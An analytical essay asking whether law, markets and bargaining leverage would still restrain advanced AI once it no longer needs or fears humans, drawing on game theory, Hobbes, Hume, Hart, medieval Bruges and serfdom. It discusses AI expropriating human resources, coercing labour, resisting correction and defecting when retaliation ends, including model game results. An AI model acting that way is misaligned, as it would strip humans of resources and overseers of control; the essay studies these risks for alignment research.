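# Would law and markets still restrain AI once it no longer needs human cooperation?

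## The argument that shared rules bind only those who need each other

Institutional discipline is restraint that comes from law, courts and markets rather than from an agent's own values. It works on landlords who dislike their tenants and on companies that would gladly cheat their customers, and many people expect it to work on advanced AI too. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni collects several statements of that hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people keep their bargaining power at work and in politics when AI complements their labour and they stay indispensable. Another economist, Robin Hanson, holds that if humans and machines accept the same law, humans can live on income from property instead of work.

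An old counter-argument holds that institutions bind parties who need or can hurt one another. An agent that needs nothing from the others and has nothing to fear from them would lack both reasons to keep the rules, and sufficiently capable AI might become such an agent.

### A bakery that keeps its word

A bakery that sells bread to supermarkets will pay its staff on time, keep its flour clean and settle its bill with the miller even if its owner cares only about money. Otherwise the staff could leave, the supermarkets could buy elsewhere, the food inspector could withdraw the licence, and the miller could sue in the same courts that help the owner collect unpaid invoices. The bakery's dependence on these parties is what it would lose if they withheld their labour, custom, permission or legal services. The cost of conflict is the damage they could do to it, such as when a court fines the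 bakery, has its ovens seized or sends its owner to prison. Dependence and the cost of conflict together make up leverage, which is whatever a weaker party can use to get good terms from a stronger one.

How much a party depends on others is determined by its outside option, meaning what it can get for itself if cooperation ends. A bakery owner with no staff, buyers or licence can get almost nothing, so the owner follows the rules. The outside option improves if machines grow the wheat, mill it and bake the bread. It improves further if machines also supply everything else the owner needs, so that the owner no longer has to sell bread, and further still if machines guard the door and neither bailiffs nor police can get past them. The statutes and contracts have not changed, but nobody outside can now harm the owner or withhold anything the owner needs, so the owner will keep an old promise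 to the miller only if the owner wants to.

### The argument in steps

Put generally, the argument runs as follows.

1. Law and markets restrain an agent through what other parties can withhold from it or inflict on it.
2. Capable AI may come to need nothing that humans can withhold.
3. It may also come to fear nothing that humans can inflict.
4. Law and markets would then give the AI no reason to keep terms that are good for humans.
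5. So humans would keep good terms only if the AI's own values supplied the reason.

The values in step 5 are a matter of alignment, the degree to which an AI itself cares about what is good for humans.

Steps 2 and 3 are forecasts that even people who accept the rest of the argument can dispute. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A moderate-power system has abilities within a wide margin of human level. It has some chance of escaping control, but an all-out fight with humans could go badly for it. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and it "may simply not need anything from humans". The argument applies in full only to high-power systems, which Salib and Goldstein leave aside because they think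 law can do little about them. They expect moderate-power systems to dominate in the short and medium term. They also warn against assuming that a superintelligent AI must be high-power. Comparative advantage, the gain from leaving some tasks to a less able partner and spending one's own time on better ones, could keep humans valuable to AI long after it had surpassed them in ability.

Step 4 does not show that humans would be harmed. An AI with no reason to keep its terms does not necessarily have a reason to break them, and it might leave humans alone. Mohseni grants that if AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, humans lose nothing when cooperation ends. The argument for harm must also assume that the AI wants land, energy or materials that humans hold. The AI might then resort to expropriation, taking property or rights without the owner's consent or a fair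 price, or it might legally outbid humans for what it wants.

The pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off humans were before advanced AI, is a better test of whether an arrangement is good for humans than the absence of war or theft. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed, and for the weaker side that can be less than it had before the two met. Both sides can therefore peacefully accept a deal that leaves one of them worse off than if the other had never existed.

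Mohseni's version of the argument goes one step beyond step 5. Suppose that AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than variants that leave some to humans. A caring AI is then at a disadvantage, and alignment lasts only while somebody reliably detects and penalises the variants that lack it. On this account, step 5 is less reassuring than it looks, because even good values need enforcement. Mohseni derives this result and the one about leverage from a model, which assumes that human leverage will fade as AI grows more capable.

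### Four reasons a strong party keeps rules

The conclusion in step 5 follows only if step 1 describes the only way institutions restrain anyone. Strong parties seem to keep rules for at least four reasons: they need the other side, they fear it, their habits or values favour keeping rules, or a third party makes them comply. The argument deals directly with need and fear. Its defenders still have to show that habit, values and third-party enforcement either fail or reduce to something the argument already covers.

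Step 5 already accounts for values. A bakery owner who is fond of the miller will pay without any court, but then the fondness protects the miller. Habit is harder to account for. Developers might train an AI to obey the law out of respect for law, without any particular care for people. Mohseni counts any constraint inside the AI as a form of alignment, which stretches the word somewhat. Such an AI would protect humans exactly as far as the law did, and the law might allow it to outbid them for farmland. Still, the restraint would come from the AI's training and would hold only as well as that training had worked. Success can't be assumed, since Salib and Goldstein judge the evidence that near-future AI agents will have misaligned goals to be "substantial". People and states plainly have habits of following rules too, and whether those habits outlast the need that formed them has to be settled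 by historical evidence rather than by definition.

Third-party enforcement is harder for this argument to explain. A tenant who sues a bank has almost no leverage over it. If the tenant wins, the bank pays because judges and police stand behind the judgment. Salib and Goldstein explain that lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers enforce the law by default because each expects the others to. An official who departs from it invites penalties and changes little, and a coordinated change in the law is slow and difficult. A strong party that wants to break the rules therefore faces millions of people acting on shared expectations, and the weakness of its immediate victim hardly matters.

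The reply depends on who would enforce the law. If human officials can still punish an AI, it still has something to fear from humans, and step 3 has not yet come true. Such punishment is another loss the AI risks through conflict with humans, imposed by a whole society acting together. But AI systems may take over enforcement, a prospect that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers. Human agencies have limited capacity, so they detect and punish only some offences, whereas AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale might catch even the most trivial. Law would then be stricter than it has ever been. The paper also warns that the people who control such agents could gain unprecedented legal power. Mohseni concludes more generally that a law needs an enforcer if it is to bind AI after humans lose their leverage, and that if the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on how much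 that AI cares about humans.

This reduction is not quite complete, because the five steps don't rule out an enforcer that protects humans without needing, fearing or caring about them. It could do so if it upheld a rule to keep order among its own peers and the same rule happened to cover humans. Hanson's hope for a shared law seems to need such an enforcer.

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality of power

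The idea that law presupposes rough parity, a balance of power in which neither side can safely ignore or overpower the other, is centuries old. In the first part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes began by observing that people differ less in strength than they suppose, since the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". He thought that this equality by itself leads to conflict, because it gives everyone an equal hope of getting what they want, and people who want the same thing become enemies. Without a common power to overawe them, there is no law, no property and no injustice. They are inclined towards peace by the fear of death, the desire for the things that make life comfortable, and the hope of getting those things by work. In the terms used above, these are the cost of conflict and the gains from living among people who cooperate.

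In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people gave up their natural claim to rule over everyone else because none of them could enforce it. A man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason to join the pact and could have ruled the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining the dominion of God, but the reasoning does not depend on who holds the power.

A century later David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of the second *Enquiry*, imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans and so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment under "the laws of humanity", but justice would not restrain how humans treated them, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In a second thought experiment,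 he left people's strength unchanged but removed their need for one another. If each person could survive and reproduce without help, Hume argued, mutual forbearance would serve no purpose, and people would put themselves first on every occasion. He thought justice extends to more people as families, and later whole societies, find it useful to deal with one another.

Comparing the two cases shows that dependence restrains a strong party only when the weaker one can withhold what the strong party needs. The weak creatures might be very useful to their masters, who can expect "servile obedience" from them, but this usefulness does not protect them because they cannot refuse. AI that still needed human labour but could compel it would already be beyond this kind of restraint.

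Hume's examples do not all support the same conclusion. Animals fit his description of creatures too weak to be owed justice. Europeans, he wrote, were tempted to imagine themselves similarly superior to Native Americans, and threw off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. In many nations, men reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together everywhere had the bodily strength to keep this up, but women could commonly "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. Superior strength is less useful to a group that does not hold together. Salib and Goldstein model AIs as a single player, on the grounds that copies with identical goals act as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. Many AIs with conflicting goals might be less united.

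Hume's passage also mixes a claim about what the strong owe the weak with a claim about what the strong will do. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier takes him to mean that people owe justice only within a society of more or less equals, whose members can make one another feel their resentment. Many readers will find that repugnant, and they may be right, but they can reject it and still accept his prediction that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt would keep their possessions only as long as the strong allowed it. Hobbes was also writing about a right to rule, which can likewise be separated from a prediction about what the strong will do. Only the prediction bears on whether law and markets would restrain AI.

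The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its modern form in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed "approximate equality" among five plain facts about human beings that explain why every workable legal system contains certain basic rules. No individual is powerful enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since "even the strongest must sleep at times". This equality gives everyone a reason to accept mutual restraint. It also makes punishment possible, because the people who support the law are normally stronger than any likely combination of people who break it. Without it, trying to punish a crime might be as dangerous as the crime itself, and the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. Hart used relations between states as a real example. Their unequal strength had made organised sanctions impossible for centuries, and international law had been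 limited to matters that didn't affect any state's vital interests.

Hart acknowledged that things could have been different, and imagined people far stronger than average and "better able to dispense with rest". This description fits AI rather well. Salib and Goldstein observe that even an AI less intelligent than a human could copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

Hart argues, as Hobbes and Hume do not, that a legal system needs willing support from enough people but not from everyone, and that officials can use that support to subjugate the rest. His examples are slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa, where members of the dominant group could be scrupulous towards one another. Centrally organised law therefore carries the risk of "oppression of numbers with whose support it can dispense". So law could survive the loss of human leverage, and courts might go on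 working well for those whose support the system still needed.

### AI with its own goals, or owners with obedient AI

The five steps could describe a future in which AI systems have their own goals and stop needing humans, or one in which AI remains a tool and its owners stop needing everyone else. Mohseni treats the second as the same problem with different parties, in which the strong side is the group that controls the AI and what matters is how much that group cares about the rest of humanity.

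The case for taking the second version seriously starts from how much powerful people rely on others today. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. AI that could do the work of both would replace the people who can now refuse orders. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about the economy. Markets serve ordinary people because those people are both the buyers and the workers, which makes investing in them profitable. Powerful actors whose revenue came from AI would get no return on schools, salaries or support for the unemployed, so Drago and Laine expect them to stop paying for these things, much as the rulers of some oil states have done.

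*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how either future could come about without anybody planning it. People steer economies and states partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Past regimes have seized property and committed genocide, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their reliance on people set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Under competitive pressure, firms and governments would replace people with AI one decision at a time, which would remove that limit.

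The second version is harder to bring about in some ways and easier in another. Owners are human. They sleep, they age, and a conspiracy can kill them, so Hobbes's observation still applies to them and step 3 is harder to reach. They have also grown up with the habits and attachments of their society. But the second version requires only AI that does what its owners tell it, with no failure of alignment in the technical sense. Current law also links the two versions. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI system today has no legal rights or duties and is the property of whoever created it. Courts and customers therefore restrain AI through its owners, and if those owners no longer needed or feared anyone, courts and customers could not restrain their AI either, even if it was obedient.

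## When keeping the rules pays: need, fear and bargaining power

Leverage restrains a strong party, whether an AI or the owner of one, only if that party would lose more than it gained by breaking its word. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) considered two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and have no court to enforce their agreement. He argued that each stops cooperating if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing.

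In symbols, let v be what a party gains in each period from cooperating, over and above its outside option, and let g be the one-off gain from a breach. A third number, d, is what one unit of gain next period is worth today. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for an impatient party or for a relationship that may soon end. If the other side answers a breach by ending the relationship for good, the party that broke the agreement loses dv + d²v + d³v and so on without end, which adds up to v × d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement therefore pays when

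d/(1 − d) × v ≥ g

With d = 0.9, the multiplier d/(1 − d) is 9. Suppose a party would gain 50 from a breach. If cooperation is worth 10 a period to that party, it would lose 90 by breaching, so it keeps the rules. If cooperation is worth only 5 a period, it would lose 45, which is too little to prevent the breach.

The bakery owner might make 30 a period by working with staff and suppliers and 20 alone. Cooperation is then worth 10 a period, and the owner pays the miller's bill of 50 rather than lose it. If new machines raise what the owner could make alone to 25, cooperation is worth only 5 a period, or 45 in total, and the owner does better by keeping the 50, even though the miller's flour is as good as before. Fear could make the owner pay again. If the owner also expected to lose 10 in a fine or a fight, the total loss would be 55, which is more than the bill. Impatience makes payment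 less likely. At d = 0.8 the multiplier falls to 4, so even cooperation worth 10 a period is worth only 40 in total, which is not enough on its own to make the owner pay.

Telser opened a 1987 chapter on the theory with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

### How language models play repeated games

Some AI systems already behave as this condition predicts, and others do not. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector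 got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The models knew there would be ten rounds, so they knew that nobody could punish a defection in the tenth.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth and last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at the start and still did so 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. A good part of Claude's cooperation did not depend on the threat of retaliation. Affonso could not rule out that Claude failed to reason backwards from the end of the game, although its written reasoning in the final round mentioned fairness and mutual benefit.

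*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments without a fixed end, in which the chance of the game stopping after any round rose from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. This lowers d from 0.9 to 0.75 and then to 0.25, and the multiplier from 9 to 3 and then to 1/3. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the expected length of the game fell, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and ended up always cooperating.

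All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and points in a game are weak evidence of what a system would do with land or power at stake. The results show that a machine can exercise restraint without fear, but they also suggest that this restraint may not last across releases. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to under 2% over successive releases, while cooperation among Google's models rose from 8% to 57%.

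### The most an uncaring AI would give up

The repeated game shows whether an agreement would hold. Mohseni uses a model to examine whether any agreement both sides would accept also keeps humans at the pre-AI baseline.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The model describes their positions with four quantities:

- κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves of its goal with each unit of resources.
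- θ (theta) is its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 it could do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it would lose nothing.
- γ (gamma) is the cost of conflict for the AI: the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
- x_h is the share of resources that humans need in order to match their pre-AI baseline.

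Humans had all the resources before AI, but they could be as well off with a smaller share, x_h, because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. If people can do ten times as much with the same land and energy, they need only a tenth of what they had, so x_h is 0.1. Mohseni uses "goals" and "preferences" to describe what an AI reliably does, without claiming anything about its inner life.

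Take an AI that does not care about humans at all. If it leaves them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). If it refuses, it has all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity, and it also suffers the damage from the conflict, so it ends up with κ(θ − γ). It will accept any x that makes the first amount larger than the second, which means any x below 1 − θ + γ. Humans can reach their baseline only if the share they need falls below that limit:

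x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The term 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on humans. Adding γ to it gives human leverage, measured as a share of resources. A suitable deal certainly exists if leverage also exceeds the share people need to keep working and keep their institutions running. If x_h is 0.1 and this second requirement is met, the condition works out as follows.

| Independence (θ) | Cost of conflict (γ) | Leverage (1 − θ + γ) | Can humans reach the baseline? |
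|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.058 | No |

In the third row, humans supply only a twentieth of the AI's productivity, but they can do enough damage that keeping the rules is still in the AI's interest. The fourth row shows the same AI after its capability rises tenfold. Humans can still destroy as much as before, but that is now a tenth as large relative to what the AI can produce, so the threat is no longer enough.

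Capability cancels out of the AI's choice because it multiplies both sides, κ(1 − x) and κ(θ − γ). An AI that becomes ten times as capable but still relies on people for half of its productivity also has ten times as much to lose by driving them away. Whether exchange can protect humans therefore depends on the share of its work that the AI could do without them, rather than on capability alone. Mohseni assumes that this share rises with capability, but this may not hold if new tasks for people keep appearing.

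Economic growth helps humans here. If their productivity had also doubled, x_h would be 0.05 and the last row would pass. But growth cannot help once θ reaches 1 and γ reaches 0, because an AI that doesn't care about people then loses something on every unit it leaves them, however few they need.

An arrangement can also rest on fear alone. At θ = 1, humans can still reach the baseline if γ exceeds x_h. Mohseni does not count this as mutual benefit, because the AI would do better if there were no humans. The AI would also do better if humans lost the means to hurt it, so this kind of peace is precarious.

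### How much alignment would have to replace leverage

The model represents alignment as the weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare. The AI gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own goal. The aim is to work out how much alignment humans would need once they have lost their leverage.

Consider a fully independent AI that faces no cost of conflict. To leave humans the share x_h, it gives up κx_h of its goal. In return humans get their baseline welfare, which is about 0.632 in the model's units. (The model sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where s is human productivity, and the pre-AI world has x = 1 and s = 1.) The AI comes out ahead only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranged, this says that α must be greater than

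κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

With x_h at 0.1, the bound is about 0.61 for κ = 10, 0.94 for κ = 100 and 0.99 for κ = 1,000, however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the required values rise to about 0.73, 0.96 and 0.996. The individual numbers aren't meaningful by themselves because they depend on the units chosen for human welfare and the AI's goal. Mohseni relies only on the trend, in which the required alignment approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

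The limit depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources must rise without bound relative to that unit's value to humans at their baseline. The familiar part of the case for this is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But the premise also requires the value of resources to keep rising with capability, and an AI that wanted a fixed amount of something would not fit it.

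If an AI's goals are satiable, the required alignment stays below 1. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters, once with the value of the AI's goal growing with capability and once without. Near-perfect alignment, meaning an α of at least 0.9, was necessary in 42% of cases with growing value and in none without it. In the combinations worst for humans, where a very independent AI bargained hard and could do them great harm, the median required α was 0.98 with growing value and 0.51 without it. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Still, the difference is large enough that whether AI goals have a ceiling matters about as much as leverage does.

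Growth could have some of the same effect. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while x_h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, their product does not change and the bound stays at 0.61. Mohseni doubts that this could go on forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point.

Even an AI with satiable goals needs some alignment, at least if people want more than material comfort. Suppose they also place a weight c on being able to correct the AI, and let ρ (rho) be the chance that they use full control to change what it does. An AI that has everything it wants will then accept correction only if its alignment α is at least ρ/(ρ + c). With c = 0.5, that threshold is 0.17 if correction is rare (ρ = 0.1) and 0.67 if it is certain. The threshold does not depend on the AI's capability, but effective oversight raises it, because an AI that is never corrected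 has little reason to mind the possibility.

An AI whose nominal alignment meets the required α may still not be aligned enough. Developers train systems on things they can measure, such as approval ratings, and an AI may come to care about the measure instead of the people. If the measure captures only half of human welfare, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.94 behaves like one with 0.89, which is too low for κ = 100 in the example above.

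### Useful and still worse off

Even when the condition on leverage shows that a good deal exists, humans might not get it, because many other deals also leave both sides better off than a breakdown. Which deal the two sides reach depends on bargaining power, by which Mohseni means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

An AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives people only the larger of what they would have if talks failed and what they need to keep working. Suppose that people need a twentieth of all resources to keep working, that x_h is still 0.1, and that failed talks would halve their welfare from the baseline of 0.63. Failed talks would then leave them at 0.32 in the model's units, while the working minimum gives them 0.39, so they get 0.39, about three-fifths of the baseline. They get this much even at θ = 0, when the AI can achieve nothing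 without them. If humans lost nothing when talks failed, they would never have to accept less than the baseline.

Mohseni also traces a path on which capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. On this path, exchange stops protecting humans while the AI would still lose about two-thirds of its output without them. The leverage condition alone would allow a good deal until the AI would lose only one-third. A good deal existed in 62% of all parameter combinations, and an AI with no concern for humans agreed to such a deal in 37%.

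Humans also get poor terms if the AI can get what they offer from someone else. Suppose the AI depends completely on skilled technicians, and several countries have them. Each country would rather undercut the others than lose the work, so the price falls until every country is no better off than it would have been without a deal. In Mohseni's model, this happens however much the AI depends on the technicians. Suppliers do better only if they hold a chokepoint, an input that the AI needs and can get from only one supplier or one group of suppliers acting together.

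A chokepoint protects the people who hold it, but not necessarily anyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI needs, such as its supply of computing. This group stays at its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. To stay at its baseline, the rest of the population needs alignment (α) of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. Part of this gap comes from the example's assumptions, which give the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the small group's advantages, the majority would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. But it is plausible that people who are easy to replace have less bargaining power.

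Competition can also raise the human share, when several AIs want the same human partners, but never beyond 1 − θ, the whole value of what people add. At θ = 0.95 that is a twentieth of the resources, half of what the humans in the example need. AIs that are copies of one model might not bid against one another at all.

### What the merchants did at Bruges

Medieval traders also faced the problem of being replaceable, and some solved it. A ruler who had attracted foreign merchants to a city could rob them, or save money by not protecting them. A mistreated merchant could refuse to come back, and under the repeated-game condition that threat should have deterred the ruler if the merchant's future tolls were worth enough.

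*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a study of merchant guilds, shows why the threat failed as trade grew. When a city already has about as many traders as it can use, gaining or losing one barely changes its income. The v in the condition is then close to zero for any single merchant, but the ruler can still gain significantly by cheating that merchant, so the threat fails however patient the ruler is. Warning a few friends helps the victim little, because the city can do without them too.

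If all the merchants join an embargo, the city has to consider the average value of a merchant instead of the value of the last one to arrive. Suppose protection costs the city 2 for every 100 of trade and the toll brings in 5, leaving a profit of 3. At d = 0.9, a city that cheats a merchant and provokes a general embargo saves 2 and loses 27 for each 100 of that merchant's trade.

In 1280, German traders left Bruges over persistent abuses, together with most of the other foreign merchants, and returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the other foreigners but ignored those of the Germans. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* attributes this to the German association in Bruges having authority only over merchants who were present there, which left it unable to stop others from trading during an embargo. The German towns then learned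 to discipline one another. When merchants from Bremen refused to join an embargo against Norway in 1284, the other towns shut them out of every German trading post abroad. Only the Germans took part in a second embargo of Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, but the city then kept its promises for decades. During a third, which began in 1358, Bruges tried to tempt Cologne away with special privileges. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

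Bruges wanted German trade throughout this period, but its conduct changed when the German merchants became able to withhold it together. They could also leave, unlike many people whose work was at least as valuable.

### Serfs, slaves and the value of their work

*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) examines why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. The state in Moscow was fighting long wars and had too little tax revenue to pay for them, so it gave its soldiers land and expected peasants to work it. But land was plentiful and peasants were scarce. Peasants could go to a landowner who offered better terms, and many left for the newly conquered country along the Volga. As long as they could move, competition between employers would give them nearly everything their labour produced, so the government gradually took away their right to move.

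Need caused this coercion. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. Where land is free, a landowner must pay a hired worker at least what he could earn on his own farm, which leaves the landowner nothing. The landowner can then live off the land only if somebody stops the worker from leaving. In Russia the law, which might have protected the peasants' contracts, instead tied them to the land, and their masters took much of what they produced.

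Domar acknowledged that scarce labour gives landowners a motive for serfdom, but that they also need a government willing and able to impose it. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar suspected that English landowners were too divided to demand it. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, other historians argued that scarce labour weakened serfdom, because peasants could move to holdings that had fallen vacant.

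*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who both offers a worker terms and spends money on force. The paper calls this force "guns", a term that covers guards, confiscated papers and friendly courts. A worker who refuses the terms still gets away, but suffers the force first. If the worker's outside option is worth 10 and the force takes away 4, the worker will accept any terms worth at least 6, so the employer offers 6.

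In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more force when the worker's output is more valuable, and less when force is expensive or the worker has a better alternative. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive master, the reverse of what usually happens in a free labour market. This is because an employer who wants a lot of effort must reward success often, and force lets the employer make each reward smaller. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also improves their alternatives, which makes coercion less profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in western Europe after the Black Death. In eastern Europe, western demand kept grain prices high and there were few strong towns to escape to, so serfdom grew as the population fell.

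This result is uncomfortable for humans who hope to stay useful to AI, because the more valuable their work, the more an AI with overwhelming power would gain by forcing them to do it. Force makes refusal worse, as the threat of loss did in Mohseni's bargaining model. The comparison has limits, since Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers do not compete for workers they already hold. In their model, coerced workers also have a reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to their master, because greater productivity would bring more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a possible explanation of why forced labour is rarer in work that takes care and specialised skill. Force might therefore be a poor way for an AI to get expert judgement from people, though it would work better for tasks like carrying and digging.

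People would not regain good terms once their work was no longer needed, either. Domar argued that in a society without technical progress, a growing population eventually drives a free worker's wage down to bare subsistence. Owning people then becomes pointless, so masters free them, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor".

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about an AI that is far stronger than humans, cares nothing for them and still wants what they produce. Thompson starts with an AI that wants zinc and can either buy it from its human owners or steal it. If the humans can punish theft, for instance by capping the AI's electricity or computing, it buys. Thompson then removes the human advantages one at a time. If humans cannot punish the AI but can flee to a rival, it steals less than it could, to avoid driving them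 away. If there is no rival, a patient AI still leaves them enough to go on producing, because ruining them would reduce what it can take later. Humans could also threaten to produce only what they need to survive. Since the AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, it may benefit from giving them something in advance in return for a larger output.

In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is short-sighted (a low d in the terms used above). This usefully corrects the view that a powerful, uncaring AI would necessarily destroy everyone. But Thompson compares the results with catastrophe, which is a low standard, and accepts that human welfare gets worse at each step. The question here is whether people would be as well off as before AI. Russian serfs survived, and their numbers even grew, while they worked for themselves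 half the time or less. Thompson's argument also requires that the AI want something humans make. If it doesn't, its patience gives it no reason to keep them productive.

Need and rough parity can each exist without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Rough parity | No parity |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side needs the weaker | Both sides keep the terms, because a breach would cost more than it gained. Bruges and the united German merchants are an example. | The stronger side can force the weaker to work, or pay it just enough to carry on. Russian serfdom is an example. |
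| The stronger side does not need the weaker | Fear alone keeps the peace, for as long as the damage the weaker side can do keeps pace with what the stronger could gain. | Neither need nor fear protects the weaker side. Its terms depend on the stronger side's values or on an outside enforcer. |

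## What AI still needs from people, and what would end each need

In late 2026, AI still depends on people for many things they can refuse to provide. People build, power and repair the machines it runs on, customers pay for those machines, and the companies that own them rely on courts to protect their property. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing, so that machines make the machines AI runs on.

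| What AI needs | Who supplies it | What they could withhold | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | Staff of AI companies | Ideas, judgement, approval to train or release a model | AI that chooses research goals and judges results well |
| Chips | Miners, toolmakers, chip-factory workers | Output and unwritten know-how | AI and robots that have this know-how or can rediscover it |
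| Power, construction and repair | Electricians, builders, grid operators | Labour and electricity | Cheap, durable, general-purpose robots |
| Revenue | Customers, and investors who expect customers | Spending | AI that makes what it needs instead of buying it from people |
| Legal services | Courts, company registries, police | Title, enforcement, incorporation | Private enforcement that also works for land and machines |
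| Permission to build | Voters, planning boards, legislatures | Sites, grid connections, tax breaks | A law that overrides local refusals, or sites where nobody can refuse |

### Three thresholds

The claim that AI will stop needing humans can mean at least three things. AI no longer needs people at the margin when losing one more worker would barely affect it. It no longer needs them for survival when it could keep its own hardware running if every person vanished. It no longer needs them for growth when it could also expand about as fast without them. The first can happen long before the others. Medieval Bruges, for example, could do without any one German merchant while still needing German merchants as a group.

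In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, proposes measuring a sector's need for people by how far its output would fall if they all stopped working. In every major sector the answer has always been 100%, because even the best combine harvester stands idle without a farmer. AI reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%. It reaches parity when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down.

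The contributions of people and machines can add up to more than 100% when production depends on both. Cotra points out that farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yield without modern machinery, and all of it without people. AI could therefore do nine-tenths of the work in a sector and still produce nothing there without people. The relevant quantity in Mohseni's model is θ, the fraction of its productivity that AI would keep without people, and at adequacy θ is barely above zero.

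The argument about law and markets requires something close to the growth threshold. If AI could survive alone but at a tenth of its former output, it would lose nine-tenths of that output by driving people away. The exception is AI that could rebuild quickly. Suppose its output would have stayed at 100 a year with human help, but falls to 10 without it and then doubles every year until it is back at 100. If next year's output is worth 0.9 of this year's, the AI loses about 23% of the value of its expected output by driving people away. If it recovered fully after one year, it would lose only 9%. That is less than the tenth of all resources that people needed in the earlier example, so they could no longer count on their baseline. For patient AI that can rebuild fast, the survival and growth thresholds are nearly the same.

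Whether AI can survive without people matters more for the risk of human extinction. Cotra observed in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence that AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would also destroy itself.

### Research and engineering inside AI companies

AI has gone furthest towards replacing people in AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). By September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

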